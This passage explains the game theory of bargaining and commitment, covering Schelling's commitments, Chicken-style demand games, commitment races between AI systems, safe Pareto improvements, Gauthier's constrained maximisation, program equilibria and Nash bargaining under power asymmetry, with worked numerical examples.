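The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he defined a strategic commitment as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". Suppose a seller would accept anything above $300,000 for a house, a buyer would pay up to $400,000, and both know this. If the buyer can make herself unable to pay more than $301,000, the seller has to take that or lose the sale. The buyer does better because she has fewer options. In a passage that Baliga and Sjöström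 quote, Schelling wrote that the object is "to be first with a firm offer".

Schelling then imagined the two bargaining by letter. A letter binds its writer as soon as it is signed, but the other person learns of it only when it arrives. While the buyer's letter is in the post, the seller may sign one refusing any price below $399,000. The sale then fails, though both would have been happy with $350,000.

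### Hard and soft demands

Suppose A and B dispute $100 and a war is worth $10 to each, because the odds are even and fighting costs each of them $40. Before they meet, each chooses whether to be hard or soft. A hard player binds itself to demand $70. A soft player stays free, so it splits the money evenly with another soft player and accepts $30 from a hard one. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

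| | B is soft | B is hard |
|---|---|---|
| A is soft | $50, $50 | $30, $70 |
| A is hard | $70, $30 | $10, $10 |

A does better by being hard if B is soft, and by being soft if B is hard. So in one equilibrium A is hard and B is soft, and in another the roles are reversed. Game theorists call this game Chicken, after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

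The players are in identical positions, so nothing tells them which one should give way. In the equilibrium that treats them alike, each is hard with the same probability *h*, which must make the two choices equally good:

10*h* + 70(1 − *h*) = 30*h* + 50(1 − *h*)

This gives *h* = 1/2. They go to war in one case out of four, and each expects $40, which is $10 less than an even split would give.

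Each player knows the other's strength and ends, including what war is worth to the other, and is unsure only about a choice the other is making at the same moment. They could sign a binding agreement to split the money evenly, but each has a reason to arrive at the meeting already committed. To prevent this, they would have to agree not to commit before either had the chance to do so. Baliga and Sjöström follow Schelling in assuming that such an early agreement is impossible, because commitment tactics are part of the bargaining itself. On Clifton's list of causes, a fight that starts this way is a failure to coordinate.

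The two sides could avoid a fight by agreeing, before they make their demands, to toss a coin that both can see. The winner makes the hard demand and the loser makes the soft one, so each expects $50 on average before the toss. Neither gains by ignoring the result, since the winner would get $50 instead of $70 by switching to the soft demand, and the loser would get $10 instead of $30 by switching to the hard one.

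### When commitments become more reliable

A government may try to commit itself by occupying disputed land or claiming it in public, hoping to make retreat too humiliating to consider, but the attempt can fail. Schelling noted that when the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba but left 15,000 troops there, people could have seen this as a defeat for either side.

Baliga and Sjöström describe models in which each attempt to commit succeeds with probability *q*, and a player whose attempt fails is free to concede. Each player demands the most that an uncommitted opponent would accept, here $90. Conceding then leaves a player with $10, the same as war, so a player never does worse by being committed. If attempts cost almost nothing, both players try, and they go to war if both succeed, with probability *q*². Each expects 50 − 40*q*² dollars. Raising the success rate of attempts from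 30 to 90 percent raises the chance of war from 9 to 81 percent and lowers each player's expected payoff from $46.40 to $17.60.

Being able to commit more reliably can therefore leave both players worse off, even though it would also let them make trustworthy promises of peace. Clifton raises this as a problem for attempts to make AI systems more peaceful by improving their ability to commit.

Making war more destructive may not make it less likely either. In another version of the model, each player has a cost of committing that only it knows. Suppose this cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40, and half of all attempts to commit succeed. If war is worth $30 to each player, the chance of war is about 1 percent. If war is worth only $10, the chance rises to 4 percent, because an uncommitted opponent will now concede $90 instead of $70, so more players try to commit.

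Baliga and Sjöström cite the historian Higonnet's account of how France and Britain came to fight in North America in the 1750s. Both governments sent expeditions and built forts in the disputed Ohio valley to support their claims, and neither wanted a war. But local commanders acted in ways their governments had not foreseen, the two forces clashed, and neither side felt able to back down.

### The race to commit

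If the first to commit wins, each side has a reason to hurry. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) is mainly about advanced AI systems, but its argument covers any agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and will yield to a threat the other side has already committed to. An agent counts as first if the other learns of its commitment before making its own, so being first is not strictly a matter of time.

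Both agents would be safer if they took the time to learn about each other and think about what to demand. But each gains individually by committing earlier, when it knows less, so even an intelligent agent may commit before it has thought far enough ahead to see the disaster coming.

Kokotajlo also considers the objection that people rarely carry out devastating threats. One reason may be that people find it hard to commit themselves to a threat. A friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten, as a toddler, to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately she couldn't commit to it. A program might be able to make such a threat irrevocable by changing its own code.

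The demand game suggests one limit on the race, because an agent gains by committing only if the other is still free to give way. Once it thinks the other has more likely than not committed already, it does better to stay soft. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is serious. A 2025 essay, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that agents could escape such pressure by not trying to predict each other until they had committed. Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that a small overlap between two demands need not escalate into disaster.

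### Two ideas of a fair deal

Agents can also make incompatible demands without trying to gain an advantage. Suppose A thinks equal shares are fair and will accept nothing less than half of the $100. B did more of the work that produced the money and thinks its fair share is $70. If both have bound themselves to resist unfair demands, they will fight.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied this problem with a game in which two people each choose a concert. If both hear Bach, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both hear Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they go separately, both get nothing. Bach gives the higher total, 5 against 4, while Stravinsky is better for whoever does worse, 2 against 1. Tossing a fair coin gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which has the highest product, another standard some theorists use. These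 standards lead to different choices because the players' positions differ. If Bach gave them 3 and 2, and Stravinsky 2 and 3, every impartial standard would lead to a fair coin toss.

The first two standards also depend on the arbitrary scale of each person's payoffs, as the highest total did with Bill and Rose's caps. If we multiply the second person's payoffs by 10, Stravinsky has the higher total, 22 against 14, while Bach is better for whoever gets less, 4 against 2. So two people who both want to maximise the total may still disagree about which concert does so.

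Stastny and colleagues trained computer programs separately and then had them play repeated games of this kind. Training methods that usually produce cooperation failed when the programs had learned to favour different outcomes. Programs that could switch between several standards of fairness cooperated significantly more often. But a player that accepts several standards can end up with whichever one a stubborn partner prefers, which gives the partner a reason to be stubborn.

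Clifton mentions a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for agents with different standards of fairness. In the dispute over the $100, A would sometimes accept a demand it considered unfair, but not often enough for B to profit from making it. If B demands $70, A accepts with a probability just under 2/3 and otherwise fights. B then expects slightly less than

2/3 × $70 + 1/3 × $10 = $50

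so it gains nothing by asking for more than A thinks is fair. If B demanded only $60, A could accept almost four times in five, so smaller disagreements lead to fewer fights. If B sincerely believes it is owed $70 and insists on it, they still fight about a third of the time, but that is better than fighting every time.

### Demands that give way

A and B could try to avoid war by making their demands conditional. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource before either can see what the other has done. Each could instead demand 60 percent unless the other had made an incompatible commitment, but an opponent who expects this has a reason to demand more.

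Suppose a player in the $100 game can make a revocable demand for $70. The player gets $70 against a soft opponent but lowers the demand to $30 against a hard one. If both players make revocable demands, both lower them to $50. A revocable demand is never worse than being soft and is sometimes better, so neither player has a reason to be soft. The players now choose between a hard demand and a revocable one, and the payoffs are those in the table above, with "revocable" in place of "soft". In the equilibrium where both players use the same strategy, they still go to war in one case out of four.

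### When to commit and when to learn more

Either side could also wait to see what the other has done. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) divides an interaction into two phases. In the first, each agent can commit to all or part of a bargaining procedure, and can open or close channels through which it would learn of the other's commitments. It can also prepare by thinking or by improving its ability to commit. The second phase begins when each agent knows the complete procedure the other has chosen. The agents then state their demands and what they will do if bargaining fails. The model assumes that all commitments are credible and that there is no private information, so incompatible demands are the only remaining cause of a fight.

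An agent in this model can commit early to treating both sides impartially and choose its actual demand later, when it knows more. But looking at the other side's commitments can leave an agent worse off, as DiGiovanni's *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026) explains. Suppose B can look up A's procedure before choosing its own, and A's procedure can depend on whether B looked. B probably looked because it wanted to avoid a clash, so A has a reason to demand more if B looked. In the $100 game, B would then get $30 for certain. If B thinks A is equally likely to be hard or soft, it expects $40 from choosing without looking, so it may prefer to stay ignorant and risk a war.

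An agent may protect itself by cutting off information from the other side. Suppose A is working on a careful procedure but cannot commit to it yet. B might use the delay to lock in a high demand, but only if it expects A to find out and give way. If A can show that it will not find out, B has less reason to make the demand. This would be like leaving the other person's letters unopened, as in Schelling's example. The tactic is dangerous because B may be doing the same.

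DiGiovanni therefore doubts that such agents will reach an equilibrium, in which each has in effect judged the other's strategy correctly. Each has an incentive not to find out what the other has chosen, and its evidence about the other may come from past disputes with much lower stakes. The one-in-four chance of war in the demand game assumes an equilibrium. If each player instead maximises expected utility while believing there is a 60 percent chance that the other is soft, both are hard and war is certain. If each puts that chance at 40 percent, both are soft and there is no war.

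If two agents were sure they reasoned in exactly the same way, each could conclude that the other would choose as it did. Each would then have reason to be soft, because $50 from both being soft is better than $10 from both being hard. DiGiovanni replies that even agents with the same theory of rational choice may describe the situation differently or notice different evidence.

### Making a clash less costly

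Agents that cannot be sure of avoiding incompatible demands could try to limit the damage. Clifton suggests nested rounds of bargaining, so that if the first demands are incompatible, the agents move on to a fallback round, and then to another if that fails.

A fallback can make both players worse off if they count on it. Suppose it raises the value of a clash from $10 to $20 for each player, and a hard player still demands $70. Being hard is now less risky, so in the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each is hard two-thirds of the time instead of half. They clash in 44 percent of cases, and each expects about $36.70, down from $40 without the fallback. If both had stayed hard only half the time, the fallback would have raised each player's expected payoff to $42.50.

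*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) proposed a way to limit the damage without changing the demands. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" if the parties can be sure of this without knowing how the bargaining will go.

Suppose A and B each send a representative to bargain. By default, the representatives would play the game in the table, and A and B have no idea how. A and B agree to replace war with a harmless lottery that has the same odds, but they tell their representatives to treat the lottery as just as bad as war. The game looks the same to the representatives, so they should make the same demands as before. If those demands are compatible, the outcome is the same as before. If they clash, A and B each expect $50 from the lottery instead of $10 from the war. Neither is worse off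 in either case, and they do not have to agree on what is fair or how likely a clash is.

A related idea is to redirect threats. Clifton describes designing an AI system to respond to a harmless act, such as simulating clouds, as if it were a serious harm. An extorter could then threaten to simulate clouds and get the same concessions as from a threat of real harm. If the system refused and the extorter carried out the threat, nobody would be hurt.

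In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), players first bind themselves to take certain real actions depending on the result of a "token game", in which the moves are only words. They then play the token game, which has the same strategic structure as the original, so they should expect it to go the same way. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let players destroy some of their own payoffs, pay each other, or sign insurance-like contracts with outsiders. In their experiments, these methods did substantially better than earlier ones.

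An arrangement that makes everyone better off can still fail to attract them. The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses three obstacles:

- A side that expects protection from the worst outcome may choose a higher demand from the start. Its opponent may then refuse to take part unless it can check that this has not happened.
- A side may stay out and bargain harder against those who take part.
- The sides may insist on different safe improvements. For example, one may want a lottery with the war's odds and the other an even split whenever demands clash, which gives them something new to bargain over.

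*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that bargain through computer programs able to read each other's code. The programs first make their original demands. If these clash, they propose less destructive outcomes and accept one that both proposed. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, each agent prefers to use such a program, and none ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands. In a clash between two demands for $70, each would get at least $30 instead of $10. To avoid rewarding aggression, an agent accepts only fallback outcomes that give the other no more than the other would have got by fully conceding.

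One assumption is that agents do not expect those who stay out to bargain harder against them. Another is that each agent can verify how the other would have acted against a different program, which two governments could hardly do.

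## Is it rational to keep an agreement when breaking it would pay?

Governments can rarely read each other's plans the way one program reads another, so they mostly rely on promises. Suppose Bill and Rose promise to exchange caps. If Rose hands hers over, Bill gets 3 by keeping his promise and 5 by breaking it, and Rose faces the same payoffs if Bill hands his over. Friends might keep their promises anyway, but agents with unrelated ends need a reason that doesn't depend on caring about each other or sharing a morality. They may have one if they will meet again, if others can tell what kind of agent they are, or if each can make a binding promise that depends on the other's.

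### Meeting again

Suppose Bill and Rose play repeatedly, with new caps each time. Each values a payoff in the next round at a fraction *δ* of the same payoff now, because they are impatient or because there may be no next round. Each gives as long as both have always given, and keeps for ever once either has kept.

1. If Bill always gives, he gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − *δ*).
2. If he keeps his cap now, he gets 5 in this round and 1 in every later round, because Rose will never give again. That is worth 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*).
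3. Giving is at least as good if 3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Multiplying by 1 − *δ* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*δ*, so *δ* must be at least 1/2.

An even chance of another round is therefore enough if the players are otherwise patient. At *δ* = 0.9, giving is worth 30 to Bill and cheating only 14.

The players don't need similar ends for this to work. Bill's threshold is his gain from cheating once, 5 − 3, divided by the difference between his payoffs from cheating and from being punished, 5 − 1. It doesn't depend on Rose's payoffs.

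The threat is credible because once both are keeping their caps, neither gains by being the only one to give. It is also harsh, since a single misunderstanding ends the exchange for good. If the players instead punish cheating for two rounds and then start giving again, a player who cheats gains 2 now and loses 2 in each of the next two rounds. That deters cheating if *δ* is at least about 0.62. One round of punishment would not deter anyone who discounts the future at all.

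There must also be no round that both players know will be the last. If they knew that round 100 was the last, both would cheat in it, because they would have no later exchange to lose. Since both would cheat in round 100 anyway, neither would have anything to lose by cheating in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### Too many equilibria

Repetition makes many other outcomes possible too. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because it was well known among them before anyone published it. It covers any average payoffs that two players could reach through some pattern of play, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the other could force on them. If the players are patient enough and the game has no fixed end, some equilibrium gives them averages as close to these as we like. In the game with the caps, neither player can push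 the other below 1, because each can keep their own cap.

An exchange in every round, worth 3 each, meets this condition. So does an arrangement in which Bill gives every time and Rose gives only every other time, so that he averages 1.5 and she averages 4. If Rose will stop giving permanently once Bill refuses, he does better to accept this arrangement as long as *δ* is at least about 0.85. It is also an equilibrium for both to keep their caps in every round. A long future therefore lets rational agents cooperate, but one may also exploit the other, or they may never start cooperating, depending on what each expects of the other.

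### When a long future favours fighting

A player whose opponent breaks an agreed cap can punish the cheat in the next round, but the winner of a war may be able to remove the loser for good. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, argue that agents who settle peacefully give up the chance of a permanent advantage. If an advantage today carries over to tomorrow, the rewards of war compound, so a longer future can make war more attractive.

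Suppose A and B share $100 a year equally, and each has to spend $10 of its share on weapons, so peace is worth $40 a year to each. If they fight, both get nothing this year. Each has an even chance of winning, and the winner gets the whole $100 every year after that and needs no weapons. In total, peace is worth 40/(1 − *δ*) to each side and war is worth 50*δ*/(1 − *δ*), so both prefer war if *δ* is above 0.8. At *δ* = 0.5, peace is worth $80 and war $50, but at *δ* = 0.9, peace is worth $400 and war $450. Agents patient enough to exchange caps honestly may have a *δ* above 0.8 and therefore prefer war.

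The weapons cause the trouble here, as they did in the armed peace that cost more than war. If A and B could bind themselves to disarm, peace would be worth $50 a year to each, more than war could ever be. McBride and Skaperdas (2005), in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, therefore study adversaries who cannot enforce long-term contracts about arms. Their model has no last period, so the fighting in it does not come from agents cheating near a known end. A laboratory experiment in their later paper, *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014), supported the prediction.

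### Becoming an agent who keeps agreements

Many agents deal with each other only once. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that rational agents would keep fair agreements even then, whatever their ends. Gauthier accepted that rationality means pursuing one's own utility, but thought that always choosing the act with the highest expected utility was self-defeating. As Darwall (1986) explains the argument in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, people who always choose this way often do worse by their own standards than people who keep mutually beneficial agreements, because others will make such agreements only with people who will keep them.

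Gauthier used the term "straightforward maximiser" for an agent who always takes the best available act. A constrained maximiser keeps a fair agreement if she expects to end up better off than if nobody cooperated. She doesn't cooperate with someone she expects to cheat. But if Rose hands over her cap first and Bill is a constrained maximiser, he will hand over his, even though he already has hers and will never see her again.

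MacIntosh divides the argument into two steps in *Two Gauthiers?*. The first is that it is rational to acquire this disposition, because it brings the highest utility an agent can realistically get from dealing with others who have it. The second is that it is rational to act on the disposition once an agent has it.

The first step depends on how well agents can read each other. Suppose a fraction *r* of the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, with probability *p* they recognise each other and exchange caps. When one of them meets a straightforward maximiser, with probability *q* she trusts him and he takes her cap. In every other case, both keep their caps and get 1.

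1. A constrained maximiser gains 2 from each exchange and loses 1 each time someone exploits her, so she expects 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*.
2. A straightforward maximiser gains 4 each time he exploits someone, so he expects 1 + 4*rq*.
3. The constrained maximiser does better if *p*/*q* is greater than (1 + 3*r*)/(2*r*).

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they do better than straightforward ones only when *p* is more than 2.5 times *q*. With *p* at 80 percent and *q* at 20 percent, a constrained maximiser expects 1.7 and a straightforward one 1.4. If *q* rises to 40 percent, the constrained maximiser expects 1.6 and the straightforward one 1.8.

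The required ratio of *p* to *q* falls to 2 when everyone else is constrained. It rises to 6.5 when only a tenth of the population is, and to more than 51 when only one person in a hundred is. So the disposition may serve agents well where it is already common but do little for the first few who adopt it. The calculation again uses only each agent's own payoffs, so a miser and a conservationist can both have reason to become trustworthy.

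### Rational to have, irrational to act on

The second step is harder to defend. Gauthier holds that keeping an agreement can be rational even when the agent knows that breaking it would be better for her. Parfit tried to refute this in *Reasons and Persons* and again in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001). In the earlier book, he imagined an armed robber who orders a man to open his safe and threatens to kill the man's children if he refuses. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a few minutes, so threats no longer work on him and the robber has nothing to gain by making them. Taking the drug was rational, but that doesn't make what he does under its influence rational.

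If a useful disposition always made the resulting acts rational, it could make carrying out a threat rational too. Suppose A profits from being the kind of agent who starts a ruinous war whenever anyone refuses it $70. If someone does refuse, Gauthier's reasoning seems to imply that the war is rational. Gauthier denied that rational agents would carry out such threats, partly because doing so would not maximise their utility. But giving Rose a cap once Bill has hers would not maximise Bill's utility either, so Gauthier needs another way to distinguish the promise from the threat. A second reason, that agents do better if they all renounce threats, is more promising, though a single agent may still gain by being the only one who makes them.

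Whether the act deserves to be called rational matters less for predicting what agents will do. An agent that really has the disposition will keep the agreement. In practice, it is hard to acquire the disposition and keep it when tempted. People manage this partly through conscience, but someone who would feel guilty about taking Rose's cap gets less than 5 from taking it. If guilt lowers his payoff by more than 2, he isn't in a prisoner's dilemma, and we don't need a special theory of rationality to explain his honesty.

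Gauthier also asked for more than honesty about promises. His constrained maximisers act on terms close to those they would have accepted in a fair negotiation, even if none took place. Agents could save a lot of time and fighting if they all did this. But people are seldom bound by agreements they would have made but didn't. A homeowner who would have sold for $300,000 last year has no duty to accept that price today. Gauthier replied that living by such terms brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. That will appeal to people who value voluntary association, which an agent with arbitrary ends may not.

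### Good liars and weak partners

An agent does better still by appearing trustworthy and cheating. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions imperfectly but better than chance. Some people are harder to read than others, though. Suppose everyone else is a constrained maximiser, and a gifted liar can take advantage of half the people she meets. If she became a constrained maximiser too, 80 percent would recognise it and exchange with her. Her expected payoff is 2.6 if she is honest and 3 if she lies, so Gauthier's argument gives her no reason to reform, though it does give most poor liars one.

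It also offers little to people who have nothing others want. Suppose A could gain $10 by trading with B and $12 by robbing B, at no risk. A's readiness to keep good bargains doesn't protect B, because A gains more without a bargain. Gauthier did require that neither party enter the bargaining with an advantage gained by making the other worse off, except to avoid a loss of their own. But this protects only people others want as partners. Someone too ill to work, an animal or a person not yet born may have no way to repay restraint. If A cares about them, A has a reason to spare them, but that reason comes from A's ends.

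Gauthier's argument therefore falls well short of justifying ordinary morality. It works best at explaining why agents who need each other, and can judge each other fairly well, might cooperate without feeling affection for each other.

### A minimum for the weaker side

Michael Moehler's *Minimal Morality* (2018) tries to secure something for the weak on similarly thin assumptions. The theory has two levels. The first is for people who share moral ideals and can settle disputes by them. The second is for people who disagree so deeply about morality that they will turn to violence if they find no other way to settle a dispute. Moehler assumes that these people prefer peace on nearly any terms to fighting, and argues that they would all adopt the same principle: each side first gets enough to meet its basic needs, if the disputed goods suffice, and the sides divide the rest according to bargaining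 power.

In *Morals From Rationality Alone?*, Messina and Wiens (2020) model this argument formally. Two players, Rowan and Collins, repeatedly divide a stock of goods and fight whenever they choose different rules. At first the model allows three rules: Rowan gets everything, Collins gets everything, or they follow Moehler's principle. Both players following Moehler's principle is an equilibrium, but so is endless fighting, because when each demands everything, neither gains by switching alone. Messina and Wiens grant that players who want peace could reason their way out of fighting, because choosing Moehler's principle never does worse than demanding everything and may do better.

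But the players could also agree that Rowan always gets three eighths, or any other share that leaves both better off than fighting. Every such rule is an equilibrium too. Rowan may be strong enough to hope for three quarters, but if Collins insists on giving Rowan three eighths, Rowan does better to accept than to fight. Moehler can exclude these rules only by requiring that the division reflect bargaining power, and instrumental rationality does not require this.

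Messina and Wiens then ask whether a strong player would at least prefer Moehler's principle to a division based on strength alone. Suppose the goods are worth $100, and fighting would leave Rowan with $50 and Collins with $10. Under the standard rule, each gets what they would have after fighting plus half of the $40 that peace saves, so Rowan gets $70 and Collins $30.

- If Collins needs $25 to live on, $30 already covers it, and Rowan has no reason to concede more.
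- If Collins needs $35, Moehler's principle, as Messina and Wiens interpret it, first credits Collins with the $25 missing from the $10. After the rest is divided, Collins has $55 and Rowan has $45. Rowan would rather fight and get $50.

They prove that this always happens when the standard rule gives the weaker player too little. The stronger player then prefers war to Moehler's principle, even if the weaker player's threat to fight is real.

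That conclusion depends on how large the adjustment is. A rule that raised Collins from $30 to $35 would leave Rowan with $65, which is much better for Rowan than fighting. Rowan would have good reason to accept it if Collins would fight rather than take less. In the model, Collins would accept $30 because fighting would leave only $10, but the model counts every dollar equally. If Collins would starve on either amount, Collins has little to lose by fighting. A strong agent can therefore have an instrumental reason to keep a weak one alive, as long as the weak one can still do damage.

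### Commitments that the other side can read

Gauthier's agents have to guess at each other's characters. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied players who each submit a computer program that can read the other's program before it chooses a move. In the game with the caps, Bill and Rose could each submit a program that gives if the other program is identical to it and otherwise keeps. Both would then get 3. If Rose submits anything else, Bill's program keeps his cap and she gets at most 1. Neither gains by submitting a different program, so they exchange caps even though they play only once. They also avoid the difficulty with Gauthier's second step, because neither has a decision left to make when the temptation arises.

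People can do something similar through agents. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes a divorcing couple who face a prisoner's dilemma and can each hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is aggressive towards everyone, while a flexible one cooperates with other flexible lawyers and is aggressive towards everyone else. If the lawyers know each other's types, hiring a flexible one is never worse than any alternative, so both spouses can hire one and cooperate.

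Conditional promises can go wrong if they refer to what the other side does. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. If Bill promises to do whatever Rose does and she promises to do the opposite of what he does, they cannot both keep their word. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment respond to the other commitment itself, as the lawyers do, so that any two commitments together determine what both players do.

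Some good outcomes also require a shared lottery. Suppose two players each get $2 if both fight. If only one fights, that player gets $10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, neither gets anything. If they toss a coin to decide who gives way, each gets $5 on average. Tennenholtz's theorem covers only outcomes that players can reach by randomising separately. If both randomise separately with the same odds, they do best by fighting with probability 5/8, and each gets about $3.13 on average.

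Kalai and colleagues let the players run the lottery themselves. Each submits a sealed number, 1 or 2. If the numbers match, the first player fights and the second gives way. If they differ, the roles are reversed. Either player can make the odds even by picking at random, whatever the other picks, so neither has to trust the other or an outsider to toss a coin. Instead of sealing the choice, a player could encode it by publishing a huge number that is the product of either two or three primes. Nobody else could work out how many until the player revealed the factors.

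With commitments and lotteries of this kind, two players can reach any efficient outcome that gives each at least the payoff the other could hold it down to. Kalai and colleagues prove this for every game with two players and finitely many options, with each player free to make no commitment. They call their result a folk theorem because it allows, in a single meeting, the same range of payoffs as endless repetition. It also allows bad outcomes, because if Bill's program always keeps, Rose can do no better than submit one that always keeps too.

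### What readable commitments require

Each side must be able to see the other's real commitment, and the commitments must be impossible to change afterwards. The two sides also have to choose commitments that fit together. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office with an endless supply of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. People will usually manage this if they can talk first, even though nothing they say is binding, but probably won't if they can't talk.

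Tennenholtz's program has an extreme form of this problem, because it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that if someone else writes a slightly different version, the two versions will not cooperate, even though they were meant to do the same thing. One alternative is a program that gives if it can prove that the other will give. Two such programs cooperate, but proving anything about an opponent may be impossible if the opponent is, for example, a large neural network.

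A program can also run the other program and copy what it does. Two programs that did only this would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld therefore has each program give without simulating the other in a small share of cases, say 5 percent. When two such programs meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on until one gives without simulating, on average after 19 simulations. Each program in the chain then copies that move, so both give. A program that always kept its cap would receive the other's only 5 percent of the time and would average 1.2, far less than 3.

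This version fails with three players because each simulation can start two more, so the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines when they stop. The programs can then reach any outcome that gives every player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without the shared sequence, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's can.

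Hidden information also limits what binding promises can achieve. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) shows that when players have private information, conditional commitments can achieve only outcomes in which no player would gain by misrepresenting that information. Binding promises alone would therefore not guarantee peace in the earlier dispute where only B knew whether its chance of winning was 80 or 20 percent, because a weak B would still claim to be strong.

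Even agents that could meet all these requirements may not do so in time. Clifton notes that advanced AI systems might let rivals inspect copies of them, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. But they may be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can do either. An agent may also find it slow and difficult to make itself readable, and if it spends its effort on this, it could fall behind a rival that does not.

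## How do agents with different ends divide the gains, and what if one is much stronger?

Agents that can rely on each other's promises still have to decide what to promise. Having different ends can make this easier, because each agent may get most of what it wants. But each agent's share of the gains depends on what it could expect if they failed to agree, which may be very little for a weak agent.

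### Gains from different priorities

Suppose A and B have to share a forest and a lake. A values the forest at 80 points and the lake at 20, while B values the lake at 80 and the forest at 20. If they split both equally, each gets 50 points. If A takes the forest and B takes the lake, each gets 80.

If B had the same priorities as A, their payoffs would always add up to 100, so any exchange that helped one would hurt the other by the same amount.

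Different priorities also make peace less fragile. When two people were dividing $100 and a fight cost each of them $20, they could not settle if each expected a 75 percent chance of winning. Suppose each side also loses 20 by fighting over the forest and the lake, and the winner takes both. Even if each side is 99 percent sure of winning, it expects only 79 from a fight, so both would rather trade.

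The philosopher Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) extended this idea to moral disagreements. Just as two children who prefer each other's packed lunches can swap them, people with different moral views can sometimes make an exchange that satisfies both views better. The entry *Moral trade* on the EA Forum, a discussion site about doing good effectively, gives an example. Greg wants Paul to be a vegetarian, and Paul wants Greg to give more to charities that fight poverty. Paul gives up meat, and in return Greg gives 1 percent of his income to such a charity. Both think the result is an improvement, though neither has changed the other's mind.

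Pelc (2025) argues in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* that even pro-life and pro-choice campaigners could gain from such exchanges. But direct opponents can trade only if they also care about something else. The two people who want odd and even numbers of pebbles have nothing to exchange if they care only about the beach. If both also value the local hospital, and each is about to spend $1,000 on undoing the other's work, both would prefer that the money go to the hospital.

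The terms of a moral trade depend on what each person would do without it. If Paul was going to give up meat anyway, Greg gets nothing in return for his donation. Paul might even eat more meat than he wants, so that Greg will offer more to make him stop.

### Nash's bargaining solution

When A and B are in mirror-image positions, giving one the forest and the other the lake is an obvious deal. In other cases they need some way to choose among the deals that both would accept. Nash proposed one in 1950. His solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, where each gain is measured from the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails.

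In the dispute over $100, each side expects $30 from a fight. An even split gives each side a gain of $20 over fighting, and the product of the two gains is 400. A split of $60 and $40 gives gains of $30 and $10, for a product of 300. The even split gives the highest product of any division.

Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. It always picks an efficient deal, and it treats agents in identical positions alike. The deal stays the same if we change the units or zero point of either agent's utility function, or if we remove options that the agents would not have chosen. For example, multiplying B's payoffs by ten makes every product ten times as large, so the same deal still has the largest product.

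Rational agents do not have to follow Nash's rule, since many other divisions can be equilibria, but the rule helps show how strength affects a deal. Suppose A has a 90 percent chance of winning a fight over the forest and the lake, and fighting would cost A 20 and B 10. A then expects 70 from a fight and B expects 0.

- If both have A's priorities, a deal can give them 100 in total, which is 30 more than fighting. Nash's rule divides this equally, so A gets 85 and B gets 15.
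- If they have different priorities, A gets the forest and a quarter of the lake, which is worth 85 to A. B gets the rest of the lake, which is worth 60 to B.

B is equally weak in both cases, but it does four times as well when A has little use for what B wants most.

The disagreement point also gives agents a reason to prepare for fights that never happen. Suppose A can buy a weapon that would make a fight over the $100 more destructive, so that A would expect $20 from it instead of $30 and B would expect nothing. A deal would then save them $80, and Nash's rule would give A $60 and B $40. A gains $10 because the weapon makes a fight worse for both sides but hurts B more.

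### Peace on the stronger side's terms

Now suppose raiders are far stronger than a village. They have a 95 percent chance of winning a war for its whole harvest, and the war would cost each side 2 percent of the harvest's value. The raiders expect 93 percent from war, so they will leave the village at most 7 percent. The village expects 3 percent from war, so it will accept anything above that. Every peaceful deal that both prefer to war leaves the village between 3 and 7 percent, and Nash's rule gives it 5 percent.

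Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, distinguishes the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails, from the "no-interaction baseline", which is how each would fare if the other did not exist. Bargaining guarantees a party only its disagreement point. An agreement can therefore be peaceful, efficient and better for both than fighting, and still leave the weaker side much worse off than if the two had never met. For example, a village that gives raiders part of its harvest to avoid an attack may do better than if it fought, but it kept the whole harvest before they arrived.

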